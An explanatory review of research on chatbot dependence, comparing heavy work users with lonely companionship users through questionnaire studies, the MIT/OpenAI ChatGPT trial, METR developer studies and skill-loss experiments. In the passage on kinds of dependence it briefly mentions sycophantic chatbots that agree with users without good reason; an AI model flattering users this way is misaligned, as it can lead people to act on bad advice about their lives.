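# Chatbot dependence among heavy work users and lonely users

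## What the claim says and what counts as dependence

Chatbot dependence is a loose name for several ways in which people come to need, or feel they need, a conversational AI program. Some of these programs are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others are companion chatbots, such as Replika, which offer friendship or romance. The type of program is a poor guide to how a person uses it, so it helps to sort use by purpose as well. Task use means getting something done, such as writing, coding, finding information or planning. Companionship use means turning to a chatbot for company, emotional support or a relationship. Research on dependence is new. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, searched two large databases in July 2025 and kept 37 empirical studies, three from 2023 and 21 from 2025.

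The claim is that people who use a chatbot heavily for work and other practical tasks become more dependent on it than lonely people who use one for company. It grew out of a four-week trial of ChatGPT that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. Heavy users given impersonal topics appeared to become more dependent than heavy users who chose their own topics, though the revised paper reports no significant effect of conversation type.

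Even the original result did not test the claim directly, because impersonal topics are not always work and people who pick their own topics are not always lonely. The claim also compares a kind of use with a kind of person, and the two can overlap. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking social connection, which people can have even in a crowded office. A lonely freelance translator who drafts with ChatGPT all day and talks to it about her life in the evening belongs to both groups, so if she becomes dependent, either side can count her. A fair test would compare task use with companionship use among equally lonely people, or compare lonely people with others who use chatbots for the same purposes and for the same amount of time.

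### Four kinds of dependence

Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and becoming distressed when it is unavailable. One example is a user who grieves when a company retires the model he talked to every night.

Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that harms health, work or relationships. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* (2025) defines it similarly, as obsession with chatbots, a strong drive to use them, and spending so much time on them that social life and even health suffer. An example is someone who keeps chatting until three in the morning, has tried to cut down, and is now missing shifts.

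Practical reliance means using a chatbot for tasks so routinely that working without it becomes hard or unwelcome. One questionnaire item that comes close is "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making." This kind of reliance isn't necessarily bad, as accountants' reliance on spreadsheets shows.

Over-reliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong, or losing a skill one still needs. Dagnino and colleagues point to students who answer more problems correctly with AI but understand the concepts less well. Questionnaires measure over-reliance poorly because people who accept a false answer usually do not know it is false. Researchers have to check the work or test what the person can still do without the chatbot.

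Whether a programmer who cannot work without a chatbot is more dependent than the man who grieves for a retired model depends on the measure. The programmer is high on practical reliance. Whether she over-relies depends on whether she catches the bugs in the code it writes, and on whether her job still requires her to write code unaided. She may lose an afternoon to an outage and be annoyed without feeling the distress that marks emotional dependence, and if her health and marriage are fine, she has no problematic use either. The man is high on emotional dependence but may be low on everything else. He may never have given the model a task, and he may have talked to it for twenty minutes a day and slept well. He could still over-rely if he took bad advice about his life from it, which is more likely if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users without good reason.

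Researchers often study one kind of dependence without making clear which. Dagnino and colleagues found that most of the 37 studies they reviewed named "dependence" as their subject, but the definitions often used other terms, such as addiction, compulsive use or reliance, and several studies gave no definition. One study whose stated subject was reliance actually dealt with emotional bonding. When the reviewers regrouped the studies by what each had measured, they found that loneliness was associated with compulsive use and emotional dependence, while cognitive over-reliance was associated with academic stress, expectations about performance and trust in AI. So a study that measures compulsion will tend to pick out lonely people, while one that measures delegation will tend to pick out people under pressure to perform. These are associations, mostly from one-off surveys, and more than half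 of the studies sampled college or university students.

### A scale that separates tasks from company

Many early questionnaires combine all their items into a single score. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for instance, has 11 items adapted from psychiatric criteria for gaming disorder, on symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, object that people who use a chatbot intensively for efficiency and people who use it to cope with loneliness may get similar scores on such scales. If so, the scores can't be used to distinguish work users from lonely users.

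The LLM-D12 questionnaire is an attempt to distinguish the two. For *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 statements about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and gave them to 526 UK adults with an average age of about 28. They discarded statements that produced erratic results or fitted no cluster, working first on the whole sample and then on one half of it, and checked the resulting structure on the other half. Twelve statements remained, in two groups of six. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

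| Subscale | Item, in short | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Less confident making decisions without it | 3.3 |
| Instrumental | Loses track of time while using it | 3.4 |
| Instrumental | Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 4.0 |
| Instrumental | Turns to it for decisions one could make alone | 3.8 |
| Instrumental | Goes to it by default for help with decisions | 3.9 |
| Instrumental | Somewhat uneasy deciding without it | 2.8 |
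| Relationship | Shares details of private life with it | 2.5 |
| Relationship | Treats it as a genuine companion | 2.9 |
| Relationship | Feels less alone when needing to talk | 2.4 |
| Relationship | Finds that it adds to one's social life | 2.0 |
| Relationship | Uses it solely as a tool (reverse-scored) | 2.4 |
| Relationship | Has less need to talk to other people | 2.1 |

The instrumental items average about 3.5 and the relationship items about 2.4. This difference does not support the claim, because the two averages have no common unit. It is easier to admit that a chatbot is one's usual helper than that it has reduced one's need for other people, so a 4 on one item does not indicate more dependence than a 2 on another.

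A model with two kinds of dependency fitted the answers much better than a model with one, which is good evidence that the two subscales measure different things. But the underlying factors overlap heavily, sharing about half their variance (a squared correlation of 0.503). One standard test requires each factor to account for more of the variation in its own items than it shares with the other, and the instrumental factor barely passed, at 0.504. The factors passed a second test by a wider margin. People who lean on a chatbot for decisions therefore also tend to confide in it, at least in this sample.

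Frequency of use correlated with both kinds of dependency, but more strongly with the instrumental kind. People who spoke to the chatbot as well as typing scored higher on both, with the larger gap in relationship dependency. Scores on a short internet-addiction test correlated more strongly with instrumental dependency than with relationship dependency. This last result doesn't fit well with the idea that practical users are merely efficient, although Yankouskaya and colleagues consider the link modest and attribute instrumental dependency to deliberate use.

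They also deliberately avoided clinical addiction criteria, because people may turn to a chatbot for efficiency or support without anything being wrong with them. They argue that the data support this choice. Several of the statements that failed their checks resembled symptoms of internet addiction, such as losing control of one's time, so they conclude that dependency on language models must be something new. The wording of the statements weakens this argument. All seven that failed the first check were reverse-worded (for example, that one spends exactly the time one needs), and reverse-worded items often fail such checks whatever their subject. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) dropped the one remaining reverse-worded item when they translated the scale for *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*.

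The two-part structure has otherwise held up in translation. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues found it among 387 Turkish users, and Tran and colleagues found it among 386 Spanish users. Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) have since added a German edition in *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model*. The Turkish team found no link between dependency and "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. They suggest that users may be offloading work strategically rather than avoiding thought.

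The LLM-D12 only partly matches the four kinds of dependence. Its instrumental half mostly measures practical reliance, though its item about unease also picks up some distress. Its relationship half covers company and confiding but has no item on how a person feels when the chatbot is gone, so the grieving user might get only a middling score. Neither half measures whether someone has believed a wrong answer.

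### How much use is work and how much is company

Companionship accounts for a small share of people's use of general-purpose assistants. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) did the largest count, categorising more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their results: 28.8% practical guidance, 24.4% seeking information, 23.9% writing, and 1.9% relationships or personal reflection.

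Zhao and colleagues have newer figures from 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Yet about four-fifths said they had used AI for social purposes at some point, most of them presumably while using it mainly for practical things.

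We can't tell from a share of messages how many people send them. If one message in fifty is personal, a few users could be talking about little else, or a great many could be sending a personal message now and then, and the two cases have different implications for who is at risk. The categories also overlap, since "practical guidance" can include advice on matters a lonely person might once have taken to a friend. None of these figures covers companion chatbots.

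Studies also disagree on who counts as a heavy user, so the term can only mean someone near the top of a particular study's range. Zhao and colleagues included anyone who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Tran and colleagues included only people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, and nearly half of their sample used one several times a day. A typical participant in one study could therefore be a heavy user in another.

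### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Journalists were early to call chatbots addictive. Tech.co reported the March 2025 research by MIT and OpenAI under the headline *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*. But chatbot addiction is not yet an established diagnosis in either the American diagnostic manual or the World Health Organization's classification. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), a review of the clinical literature, the American manual recognises gambling disorder and treats internet gaming disorder as a condition needing more study, while the WHO's classification includes both gambling and gaming disorder.

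Some researchers think the term fits regardless. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and what they call epistemic rabbit holes, which concern knowledge. Only the second is companionship in the ordinary sense, so on their account a person could become addicted without wanting a friend. The "genie" in the title refers to the chatbot's capacity to grant almost any request immediately and with little effort. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), this capacity may feed addiction and makes chatbot design partly to blame. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), a viewpoint article, also places relational dependence within a behavioural-addiction framework.

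The case against starts with the moral panics that many new technologies set off when people adopted them quickly. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) counts at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warns against treating intensive or habitual use as an illness. It calls for convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control, among other things, before anyone applies the label. The programmer's case shows the problem with borrowing these criteria. She thinks about the tool often, uses it more each month and is irritable when it goes down. Read literally, the criteria would count this as preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal, but they would also fit the way she uses her laptop.

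The most recent contribution to the dispute is a critical review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. They conclude, however, that the studies do not show these bonds to be true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and they describe involvement as a wide spectrum. Their conclusion is about the existing evidence, so better studies could change it.

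For now, the sceptics have the stronger case on diagnosis. Their case does not show that nobody is being harmed, and most do not claim it does. A person can lose sleep, work and friends because of a chatbot whether or not psychiatrists ever agree on a name for the problem. The term "problematic use" describes this harm without assuming a mechanism.

### What trials and surveys can each show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the condition. This inference covers only what the researchers assigned. If they assign conversation topics but let people decide how long to chat, they can compare the topics fairly. Once they single out the heavy users in each group, the comparison is no longer randomised, because those people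 chose how much to chat, for reasons that may also have made them dependent, and the topic itself may have affected who became a heavy user. The finding behind the claim came from a comparison of this kind.

A trial's results also depend on whom it recruits. Zhao and colleagues point out that an experiment that introduces people to AI can reveal effects only on new adopters. They instead ran a deactivation experiment, randomly assigning existing users to have more than thirty AI assistants blocked for either two weeks or one day. This design can test established habits, but only among people willing to stop for $40 a week, and the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

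A longitudinal survey asks the same people the same questions at intervals, and can cover months or years of ordinary use. Unlike a single survey, it can show whether loneliness rose before or after chatbot use did. However, it cannot rule out a common cause. Someone who loses a job may become lonelier and also spend more time with ChatGPT, for job applications as much as for company, and both will rise together in the data. Researchers can adjust for such events, but only if they asked about them. There are few other ways to study the half of the claim about lonely users, because nobody can ethically assign people to be lonely for a year.

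## The four-week ChatGPT trial behind the claim

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether the way a chatbot talks and what people talk to it about affect how lonely they are and how much they come to depend on it. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, whose product was being tested. The researchers gave participants access to ChatGPT running GPT-4o and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. They produced more than 300,000 messages, or about eleven per person per day.

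### Nine groups and four questionnaires

The researchers varied the mode and the type of conversation. People used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive. Those in the open-ended groups could talk about whatever they liked, while those in the personal and non-personal groups received a new prompt each day. One personal prompt was "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life," and one non-personal prompt was "Let's discuss how historical events shaped modern technology." Combining the three modes with the three types made nine groups, with about 109 people in each if the groups were equal in size.

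The non-personal prompts were meant to resemble the use of a general assistant, but chatting about the history of technology isn't work. If any participants used the chatbot for their jobs, they were most likely in the open-ended groups, which served as the comparison. So the comparison later described as being about "work use" was between assigned chats about impersonal subjects and free use, which could include actual work.

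There were four outcomes, each with its own questionnaire.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1 to 4 | Feeling isolated or without companionship |
| Socialising | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0 to 5 | Contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 items | 1 to 5 | Needing the chatbot, and distress at separation from it |
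| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | 1 to 5 | Excessive or compulsive use that does harm |

A higher score is worse on every scale except socialising. None of the four measures practical reliance.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. The typical participant would not have qualified for the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which required at least 15 minutes of use a day. The trial had no cut-off for "heavy use", and its heaviest user averaged only 27.65 minutes a day.

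### What the first version reported

The clearest result in March 2025 was that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, whatever their group. The coefficient for emotional dependence was 0.10. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, adds data from ChatGPT's ordinary users and also links very high use to self-reported signs of dependence.

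The type of conversation appeared to matter too, though less. People given personal prompts ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but slightly less emotionally dependent (β = -0.06). The argument started with the finding that emotional dependence rose faster with daily use among people given non-personal prompts than among those who chose their own topics (β = 0.05, p = 0.006). Among people who chatted little, non-personal prompts made no notable difference.

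People who used either voice at first appeared less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially for the neutral voice.

In its own summary, OpenAI wrote that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage." This is a stronger claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that non-personal topics "were associated with greater dependence among heavy users." The abstract's wording is safer because participants chose how long to keep talking.

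Suppose two people each chat for twenty minutes a day. One has open-ended access and spends the time planning a holiday. The other has a prompt about historical events and modern technology, runs out of things to say about it in five minutes, and carries on for another fifteen because she likes talking to the chatbot. She is probably the more attached of the two, and may have been from the start. Dull prompts could drive away casual users and leave only keen ones among the heaviest users. In the non-personal groups, dependence would then rise more steeply with time spent chatting, even if the prompts had made nobody more dependent.

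Fang and colleagues also reported worse problematic use among people who already had a problem when the trial began. The coefficient of 0.27, which looks large beside the others, is for an interaction, and the same model contains a main effect of -0.304. The net difference therefore depends on how high a person scored at the start and can't be read as a rise of 0.27 points.

### How large the differences were

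The outcomes are in questionnaire points, with emotional dependence scored from 1 to 5. Daily time is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's use was spread around the average. A coefficient of 0.10 therefore means that someone one standard deviation above average in daily time scored about a tenth of a point higher on emotional dependence. Fang and colleagues do not give the standard deviation in minutes, so readers cannot convert this into an effect per minute.

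Take an average user, at about five minutes a day, and a heavy user two standard deviations above that. If the standard deviation were four minutes (a figure chosen only for illustration), the heavy user would be chatting for about 13 minutes a day. The expected gap in emotional dependence between them is

2 × 0.10 = 0.20 points.

Now suppose that both have non-personal prompts. The interaction adds 0.05 to the slope, and the gap becomes

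2 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.30 points.

This estimate is approximate because it uses the overall slope of 0.10 for the open-ended groups, but the scale is right. The dependence questionnaire has nine items, so answering one item a single step higher raises a person's average by 0.11. The heavy user with open-ended access differs from the average user by about two such steps, and with non-personal prompts the difference is closer to three. For a person whose use is well above average, the extra dependence attributed to impersonal conversation is therefore about one step on one item, such as from "disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree".

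Small effects can still matter if they build up over years or if a few people account for most of them. A four-week average can't rule out either possibility, but it also can't support the claim that office workers are getting hooked on ChatGPT.

The interaction may also be a false positive. The trial had two contrasts for mode (each voice against text) and two for topic (each prompted type against open-ended). With four outcomes, there were sixteen possible interactions with daily time. Testing all sixteen at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce nearly one false positive on average if none of the interactions were real. A strict correction for sixteen tests lowers the threshold to about 0.003. If the interaction's p-value of 0.006 is uncorrected, it is above that threshold.

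### Who became dependent

The first version also included exploratory analyses of which people fared worse, based on traits the researchers had not assigned. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to end up more emotionally dependent on it, as did people who had used companion chatbots before the trial. People with a stronger tendency towards emotional attachment were generally lonelier at the end. In its summary, OpenAI also identifies people who saw the chatbot as a friend that could fit into their personal life as more likely to fare worse, and cautions that the design can't establish causation for factors like these.

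If people who had already sought out a chatbot for company were more likely to become dependent on ChatGPT, they may account for some of the dependence in the impersonal groups. They would count as "practical" users only because they were randomly assigned practical-sounding prompts. They may also have been more dependent when the trial began, although the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores.

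Fang and colleagues then drew the results together into four patterns of interaction:

- The socially vulnerable pattern goes with high loneliness and little socialising.
- The technology-dependent pattern goes with high emotional dependence and problematic use.
- The dispassionate pattern goes with low loneliness and more socialising.
- The casual pattern goes with low emotional dependence and little problematic use.

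The technology-dependent pattern most resembles the work user in the claim. It combines the two bad outcomes with non-personal conversation, practical requests such as advice and explanations, high trust in the chatbot and previous use of companion chatbots. It could easily be read as describing a busy, trusting person who asks the chatbot for help all day and can no longer do without it.

The researchers built this pattern by listing together factors that were each associated with an outcome. They did not find a cluster of people who fit it, and they warn that the elements of a pattern need not occur in the same person. Suppose one participant trusts the chatbot a great deal and talks to it about her divorce, while another is sceptical of it but asks it to explain tax law for half an hour a day. If both score high on dependence, trust and practical conversation can both end up in the pattern,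 though neither participant fits it. Finding out whether the trusting practical user exists as a type would require looking at how the traits combine within individuals.

The separation between the socially vulnerable and technology-dependent patterns also doesn't show that lonely people and dependent people are different people, because loneliness helps to define the first pattern and dependence the second. Someone could score high on both, and the association between daily usage time and all four outcomes suggests that some participants did.

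### What changed in the revision

The paper later received a new title and abstract. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions," which include both the type of conversation and the mode. The new abstract omits the original's claims about personal and non-personal topics and about an early advantage for voice.

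Two findings still hold. People who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of their group, and people who trusted the chatbot more or were more socially attracted to it had higher emotional dependence and more problematic use. Both are associations with attitudes participants brought to the trial or choices they made during it.

According to the revised abstract, both people and the chatbot behaved differently across the groups. So the groups' similar scores after a month can't be explained by the prompts and voices having no effect on the conversations.

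The abstract does not explain why the earlier effects disappeared, but the first version contains some clues. Its appendix includes a mixed model, which accounts for the similarity between repeated answers from the same person, and that model already showed no significant effects of the conditions. The effects came from other regressions. The table for one of them lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations the model assumes, but only 981 people finished the trial. Five rows per person would make 4,905, and nine estimated coefficients would account for the difference, so the regression appears to have counted each participant five times.

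If so, and if nothing else in the analysis corrected for it, the p-values were too small. Five answers from one person carry less information than answers from five people. For something that stays fixed for each person, such as their assigned topic, the true variance of an estimate is larger than the naive one by a factor of

1 + (m - 1)ρ,

where m is the number of rows per person and ρ is the correlation between a person's rows after the model has made its adjustments. With five rows and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the standard error is about 1.7 times as large as it seemed. Applied to the non-personal interaction, this would turn a p-value of 0.006 into one of about 0.11. Any correlation above roughly 0.24 would be enough to push it past 0.05, and answers to the same questionnaire a week or so apart usually agree much better than that, though adjusting for starting scores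 removes some of the agreement.

This explanation is inferred from one number in a table, and the revision may have had other reasons. Still, it fits which results disappeared and which remained, because inflated samples distort weak effects most, and the effects of topic were weak from the start.

The revised result, which was not significant, is good evidence that a month of assigned topics has no large effect on emotional dependence at the low levels of use seen here, but a small effect is still possible. With about 327 people per conversation type, a trial can reliably detect a difference between two types of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores, but it could easily miss a smaller one. The result is much weaker evidence about the heaviest users, because there were few of them.

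### Why the trial can't settle the claim

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely than they began it, and also socialising slightly less. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. People's moods shift over a month, and answering questions about loneliness may itself affect the answers. Comparisons between groups avoid this problem because everyone went through the same month. They can show whether one way of using ChatGPT is worse than another, but not whether using it at all makes people dependent.

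Another concern is that about six in ten people who enrolled did not finish. If people left the non-personal groups out of boredom and the personal groups out of discomfort, the remaining members of the two kinds of group were no longer alike, and random assignment no longer guaranteed a fair comparison. The trial also provides little evidence about people who stop using a chatbot after a few days because they have no use for it, though they are presumably at low risk of depending on it.

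The trial compared topics, and lonely people were spread randomly across all nine groups. This made it a fair test of the prompts, but even a solid result for non-personal topics would have applied to lonely and sociable people combined.

A more direct test of the claim would randomly assign people to use a chatbot for work or for company, with enough lonely people in both groups to compare them with everyone else. It would run long enough for some participants to become heavy users by ordinary standards. It would also need to measure practical reliance, because a programmer who has handed over half her job to ChatGPT could truthfully disagree with all nine items on the dependence scale used in the four-week trial and score a 1.

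## The case that work use builds the stronger reliance

The best case for the claim is about practical reliance, which the four-week trial did not measure. On this view, people find it harder to give up a chatbot that does their work than one that keeps them company. It stays useful after the novelty wears off, and people stop practising the skills they delegate to it. Deadlines get shorter, colleagues come to expect the faster pace, and people keep using the chatbot because nothing feels wrong.

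Take an invented example. An analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report unaided and 40 with AI, so giving up the tool would cost her 20 minutes a report. After a year of delegating she is out of practice and would need 75 minutes unaided. Giving up the tool would now cost her

75 − 40 = 35 minutes.

The tool is no better than it was a year ago, when it saved her 20 minutes. She now takes 15 minutes longer without it because she has lost skill, so anyone who timed her today with and without AI would credit the tool with saving her 35 minutes.

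Stopping can also add 35 minutes with no loss of skill. If she stays in practice and still takes 60 minutes unaided, but a better model cuts her aided time to 25, the gap is 60 − 25 = 35 minutes. So someone may be reluctant to work without AI because their skill is fading or just because the tool is good, and we can't tell which without measuring what they can do unaided.

Researchers have mostly studied work users without a comparison group of companionship users. Their evidence is therefore better for explaining how work use builds reliance than for judging whether it builds more reliance than companionship use does.

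### Usefulness outlasts novelty

A user can get bored with a chatbot's conversation, but a tool that saves 20 minutes on one report will probably save 20 minutes on the next. In one UK trial, for instance, users' ratings of a chatbot's helpfulness stayed stable. A job also gives people a reason to open the chatbot every day.

The most direct evidence that workers dislike going without AI comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the first half of 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

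This design needs people willing to do some of their work without AI, and they had become harder to find. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. A growing share said they would not want to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across the city after getting used to taking an Uber.

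METR collected data on more than 800 tasks when it repeated its study, so The Next Web overstated the problem when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part. METR thinks refusals affected a minority of developers and of tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it considers higher expectations of AI the main reason for the refusals.

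The developers may have been sensible to hold tasks back. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. That gap reflects faster work with AI, and METR did not test whether anyone had become slower without it. It is also unclear how much time AI saved them. METR estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. It suspects that the true saving is larger, because the study was missing the tasks that AI would have sped up most.

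People may come to rely on AI even when it doesn't save them time. In METR's first study, according to The Next Web, developers reported that AI made them more productive while it was slowing them down. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a natural experiment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The experiment covered 36,000 users and found no overall change in experienced developers' productivity.

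### Skills that go unpractised

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to want the result they got. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

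The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and they were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the control group running into more errors during the tasks and fixing them alone. The AI group did worse at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior.

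Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who delegated everything to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two who let it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may simply have been better programmers.

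These programmers failed to gain a skill, whereas the analyst lost one she already had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to hers by taking AI away partway through. In three randomised trials, participants worked on fraction problems or reading questions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

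| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI / without AI throughout | Skipped after AI / without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The second fractions trial is more trustworthy than the first because the researchers screened everyone before anyone could use the AI. In the first, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers, so more of them stayed in than weak participants without it. In the second, the gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

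Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. The control group had also had more practice, and some of the other participants may just have been annoyed at losing their assistant.

The trials are relevant to reliance mainly because of the explanation Liu and colleagues offer. When AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may start to expect tasks to take less time. Unaided work then feels harder than it used to, so they become more inclined to delegate the next task, and the cycle repeats. The analyst could come to dread writing a report without AI even if it still took her only 60 minutes.

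Most of the AI group in the second trial (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. But people in the AI group who reported not using it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group. AI can hardly have been the reason, and they were probably more able or more determined in ways the short pretest missed. Such differences could also explain the result in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked.

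Evidence from schools suggests that the effect extends beyond a single sitting. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The paper also reviews a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI coach commented on their attempts, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures.

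*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation is that qualifying for those contests takes real skill, so people who had let AI do their practice never got in.

### Deadlines and colleagues adjust

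Before AI, the analyst wrote eight reports in an eight-hour day. With AI, she can write twelve. If her manager makes twelve the target, meeting it without AI would take her 12 hours at her old speed and 15 at her current speed. Of the seven hours beyond her normal day, four come from the higher target and only three from her lost skill.

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of UC Berkeley saw a version of this during eight months at a 200-person technology company in the United States. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that others would once have done, and sent prompts over lunch and in the evening, often without being asked. Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that expectations reset until "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance." She and Ranganathan studied workload at only one company and did not test what would happen if someone stopped using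 AI.

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, went without language models for four working days at the researchers' request and kept diaries. Each normally used one at least six times a day. They underestimated how long tasks would take, some put work off until the study was over, and one worked overtime.

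Several participants felt they had little choice about using AI. One graduate student said even his professor told him to use it to get paperwork over with. Asking other people had become awkward, and one participant avoided it for fear of looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who pesters others with questions he could easily look up. Oh and colleagues had picked people who already scored as dependent, so the participants' diaries can't show how common any of this is.

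A larger survey loosely fits the idea of rising expectations. Huang (2026), in *Transforming work or eroding social capital?*, surveyed 550 employees in China and found that those who relied more on AI also tended to think their bosses expected more of them. The correlation was 0.24, so the two measures share about 6% of their variance. Huang surveyed people only once, so demanding bosses may instead lead people to rely on AI.

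### Why people carry on

A person with emotional dependence or problematic use has symptoms they can notice, but a work user who misses a mistake in a report sees only that the report is finished and has no reason to suspect a problem.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers how they check AI output and collected 936 examples from their jobs. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Both findings rely on self-reports, which are a poor guide to over-reliance.

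The survey can't support the title of 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*. The quoted words come from Lee and colleagues' argument that when machines handle the routine cases, people get too little practice to deal with the exceptions. They did not test whether that had happened to anyone.

Some users do sense a problem, however. In the Trio experiment, programmers who used AI reported learning less than those who worked without it. In *Gen Z is over-relying on AI at work*, Angelo (2026) reports that half of the workers in a survey by the software firm GoTo and Workplace Intelligence said they relied on AI too heavily. A software vendor's survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that many people notice their reliance and carry on anyway. They save time now, and they may never need the skill again. One participant in the Korean diary study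 had never done her coding assignments without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and said she didn't really have the will to learn.

Feeling dependent on AI may still make people less engaged in their work. Wen, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, surveyed 1,108 employees three times between June 2024 and June 2025. Those who scored higher on AI dependence at the start were less engaged in their work a year later (β = −0.36), even after the researchers adjusted for initial engagement and amount of AI use. Employees' lower confidence in their ability to do their jobs, which the researchers measured at six months, accounted for about 40% of this link.

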